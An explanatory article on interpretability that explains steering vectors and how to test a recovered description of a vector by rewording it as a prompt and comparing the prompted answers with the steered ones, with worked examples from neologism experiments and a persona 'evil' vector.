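# Testing a description of a steering vector by using it as a prompt

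## Steering vectors, their descriptions, and the idea of the round trip

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text, to change what it writes. One vector might make the answers formal, and another might turn them all toward medicine. The vector is a list of numbers, often more than a thousand, and nobody can tell its effect by looking at it, so researchers try to describe the effect in words. To check the description, they can reword it as an instruction, give the instruction to the same model without the vector, and compare the result with the steered behavior. This is called a round-trip test because it goes from the vector to words and from the words back to behavior.

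### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in the model's vocabulary. In an example from *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), "cat" might become number 1777. The model looks up a vector for that number and from then on computes only with vectors.

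The vectors pass through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward part, which works on one token position at a time. Each part computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result back to that vector. Every token position therefore has a running sum, called the residual stream, that changes from layer to layer. An activation, written h below, is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one position.

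After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. These are the next-token probabilities: after "the cat", the model might give "sleeps" 5 percent and "jumps" 2 percent. The software picks the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling), appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is then a product with one factor per token:

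P(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Here π stands for the model's next-token probability. Anything that changes these probabilities changes the answers, and because each token becomes part of the input for the next, an early change can affect the rest of the text. Because tokens are sampled, the same model also answers the same question differently on different runs, so a difference between two single answers is weak evidence that steering had any effect.

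### Adding a vector to the activations

In additive steering, the experimenter picks a layer and adds the vector v to the activation there while the model generates text. In the notation of *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), with ℓ for the layer and t for the token position, the steered activation is

h̃(ℓ, t) = h(ℓ, t) + αv

or, for short, h becomes h + αv. The number α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes the other way, and α = 0 leaves the model alone. The vector is the same whatever the user has asked. All later layers compute with the shifted activation. Addition is how the layers already pass on their results, which makes the intervention easy to carry out, but only an experiment can settle whether a particular vector produces a recognizable behavior.

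Papers differ in where they add the vector. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) adds it at every token position at layer 40, while Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, add it only at the last position. The value of α also means little by itself, because the same push is relatively larger in a model with smaller activations. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, therefore scale v to length one and set α to a chosen multiple of the average length of the model's activations on a reference set. Braun notes that high steering strengths can damage the generated text.

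The usual way to get a vector is the difference of means. Suppose someone wants to make a model formal. They collect formal answers and casual answers to the same questions, run the model on both sets, record the activations at one layer, average each set and subtract:

v = (mean activation on formal answers) − (mean activation on casual answers)

Anything the two sets share, such as the topics of the questions, should largely cancel. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) traces this recipe from Activation Addition, a 2023 method that subtracted the activations of contrasting prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", to later methods that average over many examples.

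Taking the mean has a mathematical justification. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) look for the single vector v that best moves each negative example's activation h₋ to its positive partner's activation h₊, by minimizing the average of ‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖². The point with the smallest average squared distance to a set of points is their mean, so the best v is the mean of the differences h₊ − h₋. In their experiments on seven behaviors, this vector also did better than three other methods in most cases. With the refusal vector, the model chose the intended multiple-choice answer 90 percent of the time, compared with 64 to 80 percent for the other methods. However, the proof only concerns distances between activations, averaged over pairs, so it does not guarantee that v will have the intended effect on any given question.

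The choice of the second set also matters. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) distinguishes between vectors that subtract the opposite of a trait and vectors that subtract a neutral reference. A formal-minus-casual vector may push away from slang in a way that a formal-minus-neutral vector does not, yet "formal" would be a fair description of both. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) tested steering for register by having a model complete openings such as "She believes the new restaurant downtown" at several steering strengths, and a judge scored the formality of the completions from 0 to 1.

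### Where descriptions come from

People who build a vector usually label it with the data they built it from. A recovered description is instead a text about the vector's effect that comes from the model or its outputs. One way to get it is to ask the steered model what is influencing it. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) fine-tuned models for this, and the best of them detected 95.5 percent of the vectors and named the concept for 71.2 percent. Hiramatsu and colleagues show another language model steered and unsteered answers to the same instructions and have it infer what the vector changed. Researchers can also train a model to take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Anthropic calls its models of this type Activation Oracles.

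De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, compared several such sources of evidence on vectors for 334 known concepts. A language model judge picked the concept from ten options. It was right 85.6 percent of the time when given eight steered outputs, 92.8 percent when given a trained reader's descriptions, and 95.8 percent when given texts that another trained model had written to activate the vector strongly. On vectors for 119 persona behaviors, the three sources scored about the same, between 83.7 and 86.8 percent. These scores are good, but choosing among ten options is easier than writing a correct description from nothing, because a text with the right topic and the wrong details would often still lead the judge to the right option.

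### Why a plausible description needs a test

The describer may be guessing. Anthropic gives the example of a model that has picked up several facts about a user but has not concluded that the user is Irish. An Activation Oracle could draw that conclusion itself and report it as the model's own. A model's descriptions of its own altered behavior have the same weakness. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) warn in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* that such descriptions "may be unrelated or hallucinated".

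The vector may also do something other than what its makers intended, in which case their label is wrong, and so is any description that agrees with it. Tan and colleagues tested vectors on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions. On several datasets, the vector pushed the model away from the intended answer on almost half the questions. Part of the variation came from irrelevant features of the format. Tan and colleagues had shuffled whether "A" or "B" marked the desired answer, but some vectors worked better when it was "A" and others when it was "B".

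A steering vector can represent many concepts at once. Hiramatsu and colleagues built one by subtracting activations on general instructions from activations on biomedical questions, then had a language model name the most prominent new concept in each of 128 steered answers. The concepts included immune signaling, mouse models, scientific studies, and an increase in fuel consumption from heavy traffic. A natural summary of the vector, such as "writes about medicine", leaves out much of this detail.

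*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) documents directions, in the outputs of single attention heads, that line up with examples of a concept but make that concept rarer in the text when added. If a formality vector behaved this way, someone who described it by looking at which texts it lines up with would write "formal", but adding the vector would make the model's answers more casual. The description would fail when used as a prompt, because it would make the answers more formal instead.

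### The four steps

The test begins with a vector and the layer and steering strength at which the experimenter plans to apply it. These settings are part of what is being tested, because the same vector can barely affect the text at one strength and ruin it at another.

Next comes the recovered description. For the formality vector it might read: "The answers are formal and avoid contractions."

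The experimenter then rewords the description as a request, called the plug-in instruction, such as "Answer formally and avoid contractions." The unsteered model receives this instruction together with the user's question. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) has an example of this format, although its instruction does not come from a vector. In that example, a request to mention programming constructs and data structures, even where they are irrelevant, comes before the question "How can I make a cake?"

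The last step compares three sets of answers to the same questions. The model writes baseline outputs with no intervention, steered outputs with the vector applied, and prompted outputs with the plug-in instruction. The baseline is needed to tell whether the vector or the instruction changed anything. If the model already answers formally, steered and prompted outputs will both be formal, and so agree, even if neither the vector nor the instruction had any effect.

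The three sets should also come from the same software with the same decoding settings. The experiments in *From Behavior to Mechanism* include a control run at α = 0 to detect any drift between their setup and the one that produced the original answers. Greedy decoding removes sampling randomness, so any difference between the runs is due to α.

Hewitt and colleagues published a closely similar procedure called plug-in evaluation. They apply it to neologisms, new tokens whose input embeddings they train to produce a behavior while the rest of the model stays frozen. They replace the neologism in the prompt with the model's own description of it and measure whether the behavior persists. A neologism and its description both enter the model through the prompt, but a steering vector enters at an intermediate layer, so the round trip for vectors compares two different kinds of intervention.

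### Two other tests of a description

Hiramatsu and colleagues use a simpler test, in which a judge reads the steered text and scores how well the description fits as 0, 1 or 2. A description can pass this test without being informative. "Writes in complete sentences" is true of nearly everything a model produces, steered or not. Used as a prompt, it would change almost nothing, so the prompted outputs would stay near the baseline while the steered outputs moved away. A description can also fit but be incomplete. If the vector makes answers both formal and short, a judge will accept the description "formal", but answers prompted with it may be noticeably longer than the steered ones.

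Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe an activation and a second to reconstruct the activation from the description. The score depends on how close the reconstruction is to the original activation. This is also a round trip, but it ends in activations, and the second model has learned to decode the first model's descriptions. The round trip in the test described here ends in behavior, and the ordinary model reads the description without any training on such texts.

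### What the result could mean

If the prompted outputs match the steered ones, the instruction was enough to reproduce the behavior, at least in the respects that the experimenter measured. The match doesn't prove that the description is true of the vector, because some other text might have matched just as well. If there is a residual difference between the outputs, the description may have missed something. But the experimenter may also have worded a good description badly, or set the steering strength higher than any request could match. The difference may also arise because a model responds differently to a sentence in its prompt than to a direct change to its activations.

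## Turning the description into an instruction

A recovered description is a statement about the steered answers, such as "The responses are gloomy and evasive." A model that receives this statement above a user's question may not treat it as an instruction. It might apologize, as if the sentence were a complaint about earlier answers. Rewording the description as "Answer gloomily and evasively" turns it into a request for the behavior.

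Some descriptions need more than a change of grammar to become instructions. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the concept label "terms related to multi-layer structures or systems", which names a kind of vocabulary but doesn't specify what an answer should do with it. Other descriptions are longer, such as Hewitt and colleagues' summaries of a model's answers to a questionnaire. In both cases, the experimenter has to make choices that the description doesn't settle.

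### Three instructions from one description

"The responses are gloomy and evasive" could become any of these:

- "Answer gloomily and evasively."
- "Answer in a gloomy tone, and do not give a direct answer to the question."
- "You are a tired pessimist who hates being pinned down. Answer in that character."

The short version stays closest to the description but leaves open what "evasively" means. The model could be vague, change the subject or reply with another question. The "no direct answer" version narrows this down. If the steered model usually changes the subject, prompted answers that are only vague will differ from the steered ones even though the description was right. The pessimist version adds a character. When asked whether to repaint a kitchen, the model might complain about its own kitchen, which nothing in the description calls for.

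### The AxBench template

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark that compares steering with prompting, has another language model write the instruction. Its template tells the writing model to produce a prompt that makes responses include content related to a given concept, even where the concept seems out of context. The writing model may add examples but must return only the prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, follow this procedure with GPT-4o-mini as the writing model. In their example, the resulting prompt tells the prompted model that it "must always incorporate the concept of baseball" into its responses. The user's request, "Write a poem", follows this prompt.

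Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared prompts written this way with a fixed instruction in which only the concept changed. A judge scored answers from a small model, Gemma-2-2B, on a scale of 0 to 2. The fixed instruction raised the concept score by 0.77 and lowered relevance to the user's request by 0.30, while the prompts written this way raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11. Both methods used the same concepts, so the difference came from the wording.

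In a round-trip test, a skilled writer can fill in things that the description left out, so a vague description may pass because of the writer's additions. It is safer to run a fixed wording as well and, if only the writer's prompt matches, to check what the writer added. The template also suits topics better than ways of responding. A request to include content related to gloom could produce a cheerful answer that mentions gloom, so to test for a gloomy manner, the experimenter should ask the writer for a prompt that makes the model *respond* gloomily.

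### Position, repetition and length

Chat models accept a system message, which holds standing instructions, and user messages. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, had five models write short essays under 10 to 160 checkable rules, placed in either the system message or the user message. At 160 rules, moving them to the user message raised the share of rules that Claude Haiku obeyed by 6.6 percentage points and lowered Gemini Flash's by 8.7. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no reliable difference. In *Style Amnesia* (2025), a study of models that produce speech, GPT-4o mini followed a request to speak sadly about 50 percent less well when the request was in the system message. Plug-in instructions are far shorter than 160 rules, so the effects Eliav measured may differ in size for them, but an experimenter can't assume that either position is better for the model under test.

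Yang and colleagues put the instruction before the question in the user message. In *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024) put the instruction "Write the answer in a [...] manner" after the question. Their instruction barely changed the sentiment of the answers, but its placement may not be the reason, since they used an older model and did not try putting the instruction first.

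In a conversation, the experimenter can add the steering vector during every answer, but an instruction given once gets further back in the context with each turn, and its effect may weaken. *Style Amnesia* describes speech models that lose a requested style over several turns. To avoid this, the experimenter can repeat the instruction in every turn or test only single questions.

Models also tend to miss parts of long instructions. Eliav's models followed every rule in 59 to 94 percent of essays when given 10 rules, in 9 to 31 percent when given 40, and almost never when given 80. A description with dozens of details will therefore produce answers that show only some of them. Testing the details in smaller groups helps, but it can't show how they all combine.

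### How far rewording alone moves the answers

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, compared the effect of rewording a question with that of sampling again. Four models answered about 400 questions in seven equivalent wordings, five times per wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers differed in correctness more often when they came from different wordings than when they came from the same one. For Qwen-3 8B on one benchmark, the rates were 17.2 percent for different wordings and 6.6 percent for the same wording.

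Those questions had right answers, but open-ended questions, such as what the most important problem is, do not. For open-ended questions, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compared a fixed prompt with ten paraphrases. Entropy, a measure of how varied the answers are, rose by 0.98 nats on average, equivalent to about 2.7 (e^0.98) times as many equally likely answers. Changes to spacing and punctuation added only 0.01 nats. Because answers pooled from ten paraphrases will be more varied than answers from one, each paraphrase should be compared with the steered outputs separately.

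Other studies found smaller effects. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that paraphrasing multiple-choice questions lowered GPT-5's score by 5.7 percentage points but Claude Opus 4.5's by only 0.4. They suggest that paraphrases written by a language model may standardize the text and make it easier, and so would understate the effect of human rewording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) detected no reliable shift in four models on 262 reworded dilemmas. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), changing among three wordings of the same role prompt moved scores by up to 13.3 points, always less than changing the design of the simulated participant. None of these studies reworded a plug-in instruction, so the spread has to be measured separately for each round trip.

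Testing only one wording of the instruction can mislead. Suppose the steered answers score 62 out of 100 for gloom, and six paraphrases of the plug-in instruction score 41, 48, 55, 59, 63 and 66. An experimenter who ran only the first would find a gap of 21 points and might conclude that the description was incomplete. But all six average 55, with a standard deviation of about 9, so the steered score is well within the range that rewording produces.

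*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) separates variation due to sampling from variation due to wording. It measures the first as the standard deviation over 10 random seeds with the wording fixed, and the second as the standard deviation over 30 wordings with no sampling randomness. A round-trip report can give both standard deviations next to the average.

The paraphrases must also mean the same thing. In *AlienBench* (2026), models describe a creature from another planet, and one rewording adds the information that the creature "evolved" there. If the experimenter keeps only the wording that comes closest to the steered outputs, they should choose it using one set of questions and report the result on another. Otherwise some of the match is due to the selection.

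### Matching the strength

The steering strength α can take any value, but some values work better than others. Fan and colleagues generated 1.4 million steered answers for 150 concepts and had a judge sort them into under-steered, successful and over-steered. The success rate rose and then fell as α grew, and the useful range differed greatly between concepts. On two of their three models, vectors taken from a trained classifier needed an α about 20 times larger than difference-of-means vectors did. Finding a good strength can take hundreds of sampled answers per vector, according to *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*.

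Comparing outputs at one arbitrary setting can therefore mislead. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, difference-of-means vectors at their selected strength raised the concept score by 0.31, about a third of the increase from written prompts. The two sets of outputs would look quite different even if the description were perfect.

A prompt has no such number, only words of degree, and models interpret these coarsely. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) asked Claude Haiku to set the share of time that architects spend on innovation, using ten words from "slightly" to "drastically". The ten words produced five different medians. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50 percent, and "moderately" gave 45. When the prompt said that the share was already 75 percent, all ten words gave 80. In *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, Kim and Khalid (2026)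 trained a model to write with a requested degree of pleasantness. The slope of achieved against requested pleasantness was 0.26, while a model that followed the requests exactly would have a slope of 1. Pleasantness therefore changed in the right direction, but only about a quarter as much as requested. These requests were numerical targets, so ordinary words may behave differently.

The remedy is to vary both sides. On the prompt side, the experimenter can write a ladder of wordings, as *SAC* (2025) does for personality traits. The top of its five levels for warmth includes "extremely warm" and "overwhelmingly supportive". With S for the average trait score, the two effects are

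effect of steering at strength α = S(α) − S(baseline)

effect of wording w = S(w) − S(baseline)

For each wording, the experimenter looks for the α at which the two effects are equal and compares the outputs there. The effect can also be a distance between next-token probabilities, such as the KL divergence. These invented scores show how it works:

| Condition | Gloom | Evasiveness |
|---|---|---|
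| Baseline | 10 | 12 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 28 | 30 |
| Steered, α = 2 | 50 | 55 |
| Steered, α = 3 | 70 | 78 |
| "Answer a little gloomily and evasively" | 50 | 20 |
| "Answer very gloomily and evasively" | 70 | 27 |

When prompted and steered answers are equally gloomy, the prompted ones are less evasive. The "a little" wording matches α = 2 on gloom but falls 35 points short on evasiveness, and the "very" wording matches α = 3 but falls 51 points short. Strength doesn't explain the difference, so something is wrong with the evasive part of the description. Comparing the "very" wording with α = 1 could instead suggest that the description exaggerates the gloom, because the prompted answers are much gloomier and about equally evasive.

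Stronger steering also requires more samples for the same precision. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), the standard deviation of trait scores on a 100-point scale grew from 12.2 without steering to 16.9 at the highest strength. The number of samples needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so the highest strength requires nearly twice as many as no steering.

Matching can hide an error when the description specifies a degree. If the description is "slightly gloomy" and the steered answers are despairing, the experimenter can lower α until the answers fit the description, which then looks accurate. The experimenter should also report the comparison at the original strength.

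### Omission and non-compliance

Evasiveness may be missing from the table because the instruction left out part of the description, or because the instruction was complete but the model did not follow it.

Before generating any text, the experimenter can check for omissions by splitting the description into separate claims, here "gloomy" and "evasive", and confirming that each appears in the instruction. In the table, both instructions contain "evasively", so nothing is missing. For longer texts, a second reader can compare the description with the instruction. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* used two judges from different model families to compare each rewritten prompt with its original. Faghih and colleagues found that human annotators agreed with their automatic equivalence check on 97 to 98 percent of pairs.

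To check compliance, a judge compares the prompted answers with the baseline and decides whether they follow the instruction. The judge should not see the steered answers, because this check is only for whether the model obeyed. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) shows how much compliance can vary between models. The same request for brief answers cut their length by 60 percent in large models and by 15 percent in small ones. If a vector shortened a small model's answers by half, "the answers are brief" would be a correct description, but the prompted answers would still be longer than the steered ones.

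*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) uses one judge to score whether a prompted answer shows the trait and another to score whether it is coherent, so answers that fail can be discarded. Applying the same filter in a round trip would show whether the outputs match when the model follows the prompt. The result has to include the share of answers discarded, because a filter that keeps one answer in ten may be selecting the ones that look right.

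In the table, evasiveness rose only from 12 to 20 under the "a little" wording, so the model complied only weakly. The next step is to try "do not give a direct answer" or move the instruction to the other message. If evasiveness then reaches 55, the original wording was the problem. If no wording works, the model may be resistant to the instruction, perhaps because its training rewarded direct answers. In that case, the test can't show whether "evasive" was a correct description.

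### Phrases copied from the steered answers

Suppose the steered model often writes "but who can really say", and an experimenter adds "use phrases like 'but who can really say'" to the instruction. The prompted answers will then contain the phrase, so they will share more words with the steered answers and be harder for a classifier to tell apart from them. But this improvement comes from copying a phrase out of the steered answers. The same phrase would also help an instruction built on a wrong description, such as "be humble", so the result is no longer strong evidence about whether "gloomy and evasive" was right.

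Text from the steered answers can end up in the instruction by accident. A describer that has read those answers may quote them, and a writer using the AxBench template may add examples. A writer that has seen only the description must invent its examples, which adds content but copies nothing, while one that has also seen steered answers can paste them in. The simplest precaution is to keep the steered answers away from whoever writes the instruction and to search the finished instruction for runs of words that also appear in them. Testing on new questions is not enough by itself, because a phrase that the steered model often repeats can appear in its answers to any question.

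To find out how much imitation alone could achieve, the experimenter can give the unsteered model a few steered answers as examples, with no description. If the model does as well with these examples as with an instruction containing copied phrases, the description may have contributed nothing. Copying a phrase into the description is justified only when the vector makes the model repeat that phrase, because an accurate description then has to quote it.

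## Matching on a named trait

The simplest criterion for a round-trip test is that the prompted outputs show as much of one named trait as the steered outputs. If the trait is formality, a judge scores every answer from 0 to 100, and the experimenter averages the scores in each set. With S for the average score, the description passes if

S(prompted) ≈ S(steered)

Some traits don't need a judge. A program can count the words in an answer, or the share of them that are "like".

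The experimenter should decide beforehand how close the averages have to be. Suppose each set contains 100 answers whose scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of 15 × √(2/100), or about 2 points. Two samples of answers steered at the same strength would often differ by about that much. This difference is the noise floor, and a gap of that size between prompted and steered answers is no evidence against the description. With only five answers in each set, however, the standard error is more than 9 points, and a bad description could pass because the experiment was too small to reveal the gap.

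### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt and colleagues used a criterion of this kind in their plug-in evaluation, which tests a model's descriptions of neologisms. For each of seven traits, they added one new token to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, and trained only that token's input embedding. The embedding started as a copy of the one for "accurate" for three traits and "single" for the other four. The model could take the new token as input but could not output it, because its output vocabulary was unchanged.

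The training questions came from LIMA, a public collection of varied requests. A stronger model answered them with an extra instruction attached, such as "In your answer, use the word 'like' as much as possible." Gemma's training examples kept the questions and answers but replaced that instruction with "Give me a ~like answer", placed after the question, where "~like" is the experimenters' name for the new word. Each trait had 2,100 training examples, with three answers to each of 700 questions.

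Each example also included an answer in Gemma's usual manner. Training raised the probability of the answer with the trait, both relative to the usual answer and in absolute terms. If training had targeted only the relative probability, it could have succeeded just by making the usual answer less likely, without making the answer with the trait likely.

The seven traits were long answers, short answers, single-sentence answers, frequent use of "like", flattery, refusal and wrong answers. Hewitt and colleagues tested the trained words on 100 other LIMA questions. They measured the first four traits by counting and used Gemini-2.5-Pro, a larger Google model, to score the other three from 1 to 10.

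### From the new word to an instruction

To get a description, they gave Gemma a twelve-item questionnaire, with four questions in three versions each. The questions asked for five synonyms of the new word, a description of responses that fit the word, the sentiment of the answer Gemma was about to give, and a description that would cause the behavior if used as an instruction. One version of each question had no added text, one added "I am trying to understand your behavior", and one added that the user wanted to understand Gemma as a language model. Every item ended with "Give me a ~like answer" or an equivalent, so that the new word appeared in the wording used in training. The researchers also wrote the opening words of each reply, which Gemma then continued.

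They then asked Gemma almost the same questions without the new word. Gemini-2.5-Flash, another Google model, read both sets of replies and summarized them as one instruction. The researchers replaced the new word in the test prompts with this instruction and measured the trait again.

Hewitt and colleagues also tried single synonyms, as in "Give me a detailed answer", and these did much worse. A few synonyms look unrelated to the behavior but still produce some of it, and they call these machine-only synonyms.

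### The share of the gap closed

Word counts and judges' scores have different units, so Hewitt and colleagues converted them into percentages. With x for the average score under an intervention, b for the baseline and t for the training data,

gap closed = (x − b) / (t − b)

An intervention that changes nothing scores 0 percent, and one that reaches the level of the training data scores 100 percent. The formula also works when the trait is a low value, such as a low word count, because the numerator and denominator are then both negative.

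| Trait | Baseline | Training data | Neologism | Description as prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers (words) | 778.0 | 1,511.7 | 1,045.9 (36%) | 1,060.6 (39%) |
| Short answers (words) | 787.1 | 90.1 | 54.0 (105%) | 22.6 (110%) |
| Single sentence (sentences) | 42.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 (98%) | 2.1 (98%) |
| Use of "like" (% of words) | 0.3 | 9.0 | 9.3 (103%) | 3.1 (32%) |
| Flattery (1–10) | 1.6 | 8.5 | 8.7 (103%) | 8.5 (100%) |
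| Refusal (1–10) | 1.3 | 9.1 | 8.7 (95%) | 7.2 (76%) |
| Wrong answers (1–10) | 1.3 | 7.6 | 7.8 (103%) | 9.3 (127%) |
| Average | | | 92% | 83% |

On average, the descriptions did almost as well as the trained words. On the five traits where the researchers also tried putting ten training examples in Gemma's prompt instead, the descriptions closed 87 percent of the gap and the examples closed 46 percent. Part of this difference is because Gemma is poor at picking up a trait from examples. Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 96 percent when given examples in the same way.

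### The word "like"

The description failed most on the use of "like", which made up 9.3 percent of all words with the neologism and 3.1 percent with the description. The description closed (3.1 − 0.3) / (9.0 − 0.3), or 32 percent, of the gap. A 300-word answer would contain about 28 uses of "like" with the neologism and about 9 with the description.

A possible reason is that Gemma's replies to the questionnaire are full of "like" but barely describe the habit. When asked what the responses were, Gemma wrote of "a focus on individual elements" and of building a puzzle piece by piece. Gemini's instruction does call for fillers such as "like" and "you know?", but Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini got "like" from the wording of Gemma's replies. If so, the useful part of the instruction came from samples of the behavior rather than from Gemma's account of it.

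Gemma's synonyms for this neologism were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone", probably because the embedding began training as a copy of "single". The wrong-answer neologism began from the same word, and Gemma's synonyms for it were "small", "tiny", "little", "mini" and "micro". Some of a model's description of a neologism may therefore come from how researchers built the neologism and have little to do with its effect.

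The instruction also specifies "a solitary, introspective, and slightly awkward tone". Counting "like" can't show whether the neologism produces that tone. The neologism and the instruction could both reach 9 percent even if the first made Gemma's answers cheerful and the second made them glum.

The low score on "like" doesn't prove that the description named the wrong habit, either. "Frequently" understates a rate of one word in eleven, so the description may have been right about the habit and wrong about the degree. The result also depends on how strong the neologism is. Hewitt and colleagues trained other neologisms with a simpler objective that only raised the probability of the desired answers, and the one for "like" closed 30 percent of the gap. An instruction that closed 32 percent would have looked almost perfect compared with that neologism.

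### Averages and overshoot

The neologisms average 92 percent and the descriptions 83, but this 9-point gap understates how poorly the descriptions matched the neologisms. The descriptions were lower on some traits and higher on others, so the differences partly cancel. The average absolute difference is 18 points. The overall shortfall comes entirely from "like". Without that trait, the neologisms average 90 percent and the descriptions 92.

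The long answers are a case where low percentages go with a good match. The neologism closed 36 percent of the gap and the description 39 percent, so neither came near the 1,512 words of the training data. But the answers averaged 1,046 words with the neologism and 1,061 with the description. A round-trip test asks whether these two agree, and on length they do. For this purpose, the score of the intervention under study is a better target than the training data:

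relative effect = (S(prompted) − S(baseline)) / (S(steered) − S(baseline))

When the neologism replaces the steering vector, the description of long answers gets about 105 percent, and the description of "like" gets 31 percent.

The match on length also shows that a prompt's effect can be much milder than its wording. The instruction for long answers was to give a level of detail that "borders on overwhelming", but it made the answers only 36 percent longer than the baseline. Someone who only read the instruction would probably have called it an exaggeration.

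For wrong answers, the neologism closed 103 percent of the gap and the description 127 percent. That excess of 24 points is as much a mismatch as a shortfall of 24 would be, even though someone who wants wrong answers might prefer the description. The wording of the instructions may explain the difference. The stronger model wrote the training answers in response to a request for something "factually wrong, fatally flawed, or otherwise incorrect". Under Gemini's summary, an answer should be a randomly selected word or a random string of characters, and never a complete sentence. If the question is "What is the capital of France?", an answer like those in the training data might be "Lyon", while an answer that follows the summary might be "purple", which a judge could easily find more wrong.

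The description of refusals has a similar problem. The training answers refused and made up an excuse, but the summary never mentions excuses. It specifies a rigid, procedural manner, truncated phrases and odd characters. A judge who scores only refusal may give a row of symbols about the same score as "I'm sorry, my notes on that subject are in storage." The summary's opening also restricts it to prompts that contain the neologism, but those prompts no longer contained the neologism once the summary had replaced it. This badly worded condition may account for some of the 19-point shortfall.

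Percentages can also make real differences look small. For short answers, the neologism and the description are only 5 points apart, but the answers averaged 54 words with one and 23 with the other. Because the baseline was 787 words, a difference of 31 words hardly affects the percentage. For single-sentence answers, the synonym "statement" closed 86 percent of the gap, but its answers still averaged seven sentences, compared with about two for the neologism. When steering has little effect, percentages make small differences look large. If the baseline scores 10, the steered answers 12 and the prompted answers 14, the relative effect is 200 percent, although the prompted answers are only 2 points from the steered ones. The raw scores should therefore appear next to any percentage.

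### Neologisms and steering vectors

A neologism is an input embedding rather than a steering vector, so replacing it with a description only swaps one part of the prompt for another. A description of a steering vector has to reproduce the effect of changing the activations directly, so the 83 percent average does not predict how well such descriptions will work.

A neologism's effect also depends on the sentence around it. On five of the traits, the neologisms closed an average of 101 percent of the gap in the sentence that Hewitt and colleagues used for training, but only 75 percent when they varied the wording. Training with several wordings raised the second figure to 96 percent. A steering vector doesn't require a surrounding sentence, but its effect can still vary with the user's question.

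### An "evil" vector that the model described as dread

Neologisms can still help describe steering vectors, because a researcher can train a neologism on steered outputs and then ask the model about it. One experiment did this with a vector for "evil" in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes the procedure that produced the vector. An automated pipeline takes a personality trait's name and description and finds a pattern of activity that controls the trait. For "evil", the experimenters prompted Qwen to give evil and normal answers to the same questions and took the difference between the mean activations for the two sets of answers at layer 20. Steering with this vector seemed to work, as a language model judge gave the steered answers an average evil score of 92.89 out of 100.

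The experimenters first asked the steered model directly what it was doing. Its replies sounded evil but were somewhat incoherent, so the experimenters trained neologisms instead. The first was trained on the evil answers that Qwen had written when prompted, and it produced evil answers too, as expected. The second was trained on answers that Qwen had written under steering. The experimenters asked Qwen about this second neologism in many phrasings and had a judge model summarize the replies as one instruction. The main theme was existential dread, with only a little evil.

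To check whether the vector had more to do with dread than its name suggested, they used a measure called projection. They ran finished answers through the unsteered model, averaged the activations over each answer, and computed how far that average, h̄, lies in the direction of the vector v:

projection = (h̄ · v) / ‖v‖

The dot product h̄ · v multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. Steered answers had much higher projections than normal ones, and so did answers to a prompt that asked Qwen to be dreadful but not evil. With that prompt, for instance, Qwen responded to a question about how to become powerful by calling power a mirage and dwelling on an uncaring universe, but it recommended nothing cruel.

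| Answers | Evil score (0–100) | Projection on the "evil" vector |
|---|---|---|
| Steered with the vector | 92.89 | Far above normal answers |
| Written with the neologism trained on steered answers | 80.21 | More than two standard deviations above steered answers |
| Prompted to be dreadful but not evil | 18.71 | About as high as steered answers |

Which answers are most like the steered ones depends on whether they are compared by evil score or by projection. The dreadful answers match the steered ones well in projection but score 74 points lower for evil. The answers written with the neologism have the highest projection of all, but they score about 13 points lower for evil than the steered answers.

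Two very different texts can have the same projection onto a vector. Suppose a vector consists of 3 units in an "evil" direction and 4 units in a "dread" direction at right angles to it, so the vector's length is 5. An answer with 8 units of evil and 4 of dread has a projection of (8 × 3 + 4 × 4) / 5 = 8. An answer with no evil and 10 units of dread also has a projection of (0 × 3 + 10 × 4) / 5 = 8. We can therefore tell from a high projection that a text shares something with the vector, but not what.

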